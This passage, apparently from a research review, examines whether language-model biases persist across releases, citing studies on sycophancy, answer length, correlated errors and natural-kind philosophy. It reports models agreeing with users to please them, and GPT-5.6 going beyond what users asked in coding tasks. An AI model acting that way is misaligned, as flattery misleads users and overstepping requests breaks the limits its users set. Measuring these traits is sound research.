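Someone who finds a bias in a model often has to guess whether the next version shares it, because the version they tested may soon be gone. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes fairness audits of four widely used models. By the second round, the auditors could no longer test three of the four under the same name or through the same access route. Google had also changed the model behind the name gemini-3.7-flash, and it documented the change.

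A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Sycophancy from one release to the next

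In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave identical prompts to 106 models released over about four years. Each prompt described a choice between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, and asked for a yes or no. The user asked a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), sought agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?") or sounded unsure ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). Parikh asked about both options each time so that a model's preference for one would cancel out.

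The table compares an early and a recent release from five series. The figures are differences in the percentage of yes answers.

| Series | Early release | "Right?" minus neutral | "Maybe?" minus "right?" | Recent release | "Right?" minus neutral | "Maybe?" minus "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.5 Turbo | +4 | +4 | 6.1 Sol | −28 | +32 |
| Claude | 3 Haiku | +7 | −1 | Sonnet 5.5 | −39 | +56 |
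| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | +4 | +22 | 3.8 Flash | −9 | +16 |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B | +16 | +13 | 3.8 2.4T | −5 | +26 |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | −28 | +42 | 4 Maverick | −9 | +41 |

In four of the five model series, fishing for agreement went from slightly helping users get it to making it less likely, while Llama moved in the opposite direction. Most of the early positive effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but across six families, later releases agreed less when the user asked "right?" (a rank correlation of −0.50).

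The preference for hesitant users lasted much better. Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". The next Claude will very likely do the same, but mostly because nearly all models do. If 97% of all models have a trait, finding it in one version can raise the probability of finding it in the next by at most three percentage points.

Parikh also tested checkpoints from four open training pipelines. None of the pretrained models preferred the hesitant user, but after post-training the models from all four pipelines did, by 10 to 28 points. Three of the pipelines belong to the Allen Institute and share some material, so they are not independent cases. Still, post-training seems to produce this preference whichever developer's data is used.

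Consecutive releases can differ a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes to the neutral question 16% of the time, Opus 4.6 70%, Opus 4.7 4% and Opus 4.8 1%. Repeating the test on 91 models gave almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.96), so noise doesn't explain differences this large.

The effect also depends on how the neutral question is worded. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", both old and new models agreed less with the "right?" wording than with the neutral one, and release order no longer predicted the effect. Published sycophancy scores for successive versions are therefore comparable only if they used the same neutral question.

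Other measures show different trends across versions. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used a Gemini model to grade three Gemini generations from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic support for a false or harmful premise). Without a protective system prompt, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Across all prompt conditions, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. Either older generation's score would have been a poor forecast of the next one's. The judge was one of the graded models and received the lowest score, although Keough found that it marked its own generation slightly more harshly.

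An instruction to challenge false premises cut the average across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16, more than the rise from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5. A developer that edits its system prompt at launch can therefore make an inherited bias seem to disappear.

Developers' own tests show the largest drops in sycophancy, although these figures are second-hand. Wizwand's benchmark tracker page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-5's reasoning version. According to an online claim check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

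Independent results are less consistent. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026), users pressed models to accept a wrong sum or backdate a doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which looked at advice, found that every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. The trend since 2024 was slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

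All of these can be true at once, because developers train against the failures they measure and may leave a related habit alone. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example from emotional support, where most model families improved with each generation but GPT-5 became sharply worse at holding back advice. Its overall score hid the drop.

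### Length, creature words and trust scores

Answers have generally been getting longer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year for ordinary models and 5 for reasoning models. But when Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models simple requests that needed only a word or a line, the typical amount of excess text differed between models by a factor of ten or more.

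OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August update, reports that the average answer on HealthBench, a set of health questions, grew from 1,724 characters for GPT-5.3 Instant to 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 1,514 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the version for clinicians, the average kept rising, from 2,285 to 2,775 to 2,894. OpenAI now subtracts points for long answers when it reports these scores, which gives it a reason to shorten them. As with the reward models that came to penalise padding, knowing that one version is wordy isn't enough to predict whether the next will be too wordy or too brief.

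According to the same card, scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. The card also uses the latest versions of older models, which may have changed since launch. A trend built from one number per card may therefore reflect changes in the test rather than in the models.

Counts of the creature words in models after GPT-5.5 could show whether OpenAI's fix worked, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published them for GPT-5.6 or the GPT-6 models. If OpenAI found the right causes, the words should have become rarer. A filter for named creatures would still miss any related habit that nobody had listed.

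Some traits become more common from one version to the next. OpenAI reports in its system card for the earlier GPT-5.6 release that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for in coding tasks, though it still did so rarely.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three successive versions each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one version to the next, compared with the about 2.2 points they would expect from sampling noise alone. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse.

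Calculated from the published scores, the average change from one version to the next was 3.7 points for Mistral and 11.3 for Qwen, although all the Mistral and Qwen models tested had 7 billion parameters. On a test of social stereotypes, Qwen went from 40.7% to 65.0% and back to 43.0%. A buyer could reasonably have used a Mistral score to estimate the next version's score, with a modest margin of error, but not a Qwen score. The researchers used only 200 questions per test and adapted four of the five tests, so these figures are a better guide to how the models behave in that setup than in general use.

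### Do one developer's models make the same mistakes?

If reused parts carried many biases forward, a developer's models should share more errors with each other than with competitors' models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

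Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points for the Hugging Face models, the only ones whose architecture the researchers could identify. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated job applicants, sharing a developer added 0.021 to the correlation between models' errors, but this increase was not statistically significant.

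Accuracy sometimes had a larger effect than sharing a developer. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often, six times the developer effect. On the Hugging Face data, the same calculation gives 5 points, slightly less than the developer effect. These results don't isolate the effect of reused feedback, because models from one developer also share pretraining data and engineers.

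Models from different companies can make surprisingly similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, against a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives as typical for human forecasters. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

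Family resemblance is stronger in the answers as a whole. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) put 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and measured how close the answers were in meaning. For 21 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance. The number fell to 14 with a method that compares only how each model's answers are arranged relative to one another. Families also became more similar over time, and several recent models had a nearest neighbour from another company.

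The clearest traits shared by a developer's models appear in Parikh's pressure scenes. How often a model gave in depended on when it was released, but its style of response depended on its developer. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings, warned of consequences and offered alternatives more than the others did. Google's cited their own nature or rules at three times the average rate, and OpenAI's almost never did. Release date didn't explain these differences. An outsider can therefore predict the style of a developer's next model better than its rate of sycophancy, even without knowing what causes that style.

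### Why a shared mechanism would justify the prediction

Even if several releases have been similar, the next one could differ. A prediction is better supported when there is a reason for the similarity, and philosophers have described what such a reason looks like for natural kinds, the groupings in nature that support generalisation.

In Richard Boyd's homeostatic property cluster account, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that a causal, or "homeostatic", mechanism keeps together. No member needs to have every property. Boyd developed the account in 1991 in reply to Ian Hacking, who had argued that "people in concert", not nature, determine the membership of groups with fuzzy boundaries. Onishi and Serpico explain that the mechanism is supposed to account for the statistical association between the properties, and that it makes a kind both flexible and stable.

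Diseases are a good example. In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Chloé de Canson argues that the process behind a disease makes its symptoms, biological signs, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together. A doctor who recognises that process in a new patient has grounds to expect the other properties. If the symptoms had occurred together only by chance in earlier patients, the doctor would have no reason to expect them together in the next one.

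A reused reward model could play the same role in a model family. It would influence each generation, so seeing a bias in one generation would be a reason to expect it in the next. The account suggests three tests for any particular bias.

Creature words recurred from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, and yielding to user pressure recurs in some form in every model family. But Qwen's score on the stereotype test did not stay the same for even two releases.

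If a trait recurs because of a shared part, it should follow that part when other things change. The value leanings of the reward models built on Llama and Gemma followed the pretrained model in this way. The creature words haven't been shown to follow a shared part, because OpenAI never separated the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning data. The way Anthropic's or Google's models resist pressure hasn't been traced to anything.

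Removing the shared part may not remove the trait, even when that part caused it. In the stock-phrase example, replacing the reward model came too late, because the new model had already learned the phrase from recycled answers. To remove the trait, a developer has to take out every part that now sustains it, including any that began to do so later.

Very few biases have gone through all three tests in released models. In small models, the formatting bias comes closest, but the researchers tested its growth and its removal in separate experiments.

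### Two objections

Carl Craver, a philosopher of science, argues that human interests partly determine which mechanisms matter, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. In his view, nature doesn't fully settle these questions.

Suppose a developer keeps its preference data but trains a new reward model on them. Someone investigating an old labelling error would say that the mechanism behind the bias is the same, while someone who suspects that the old reward model inherited values from its pretrained model would say it is new. The creature words raise the same problem, because the Nerdy reward may have sustained them in GPT-5.4, while recycled answers may have done so in GPT-5.5. Craver describes a rule of splitting a cluster when more than one mechanism explains it, which would make the creature words two traits that happen to look alike. Defenders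 of Boyd's account reply that several mechanisms can together sustain one cluster.

Once the developer and the auditor agree on which part they mean, an experiment can test whether removing it removes the bias, so the objection doesn't make the predictions arbitrary. But "the same feedback" is too vague to support a forecast.

Matthew Slater argues that this kind of inference depends on whether the properties stay together stably enough, and that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An observer can infer that a plant with broad leaves probably photosynthesises without knowing why those properties go together. The preference for hesitant users seems similar. It appears in nearly every model, so it is reasonable to expect it in the next one, whatever its cause.

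Slater's view suits outsiders, who can observe many releases but few pipelines. Its weakness here is that developers keep changing their pipelines. Fishing for agreement slightly helped the user in several early series, and a forecast based on that pattern would have failed for the newer models. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict which changes will break a pattern. Stability is probably enough to forecast a trait that has held through many different pipelines, but the forecast for a trait found in only one developer's models depends much more on what that developer has kept.

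### What an outsider would need to know

Developers rarely disclose which reward models and preference data they reuse from one version to the next. The August GPT-5.6 card says that OpenAI trained the models on public information, third-party material, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It doesn't say whether any reward model or preference data came from GPT-5.5. A developer could publish a short list of reused parts and reveal little about its methods.

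An outsider would also need results for both versions on the same test, with the same system prompt and grader. The table's assumption that everything outside the first column is new will rarely be entirely true.

| What the developer keeps | What to expect of the next version | Strength of the evidence | What the developer would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A push towards the same overrated features, such as length or formatting. The result depends on the new base model and the weight of the reward. Good qualities may weaken if the reward model misjudges the new model's answers. | Moderate. Repeated rounds on small models show it; no published experiment covers successive commercial releases. | Which version it reused, which language model it was built on, its weight among the rewards, and its scores on bias tests |
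| Preference data | Similar biases, which a new reward model may exaggerate or the new base model may alter. New data should dilute errors specific to the old batch. | Moderate for reward models, weak for finished assistants | The share of pairs from each earlier release, who or what labelled them, and any filters or corrections |
| Answers written by earlier models | Verbal habits are likely to continue, even after the reward that taught them has gone. | Moderate. OpenAI found creature words in the next model's data, and small experiments show spread through imitation. | Which models wrote the answers, their share of the fine-tuning data, and the filters applied |
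| Annotation guidelines only | Similar aims, and the labellers' own tastes wherever the guidelines are silent. The guidelines alone are a poor basis for predicting a particular bias. | Weak. No study here kept the guidelines and renewed everything else. | The full instructions, including prompts for AI judges, with a record of changes and of who did the labelling |
| Base model only | Broad leanings in values are likely to remain. Habits that came from the old feedback should fade, but some biases will appear only after fine-tuning. | Moderate to good for small models, untested at commercial scale | Whether the pretrained model is new, and whether its training text included earlier assistants' answers |
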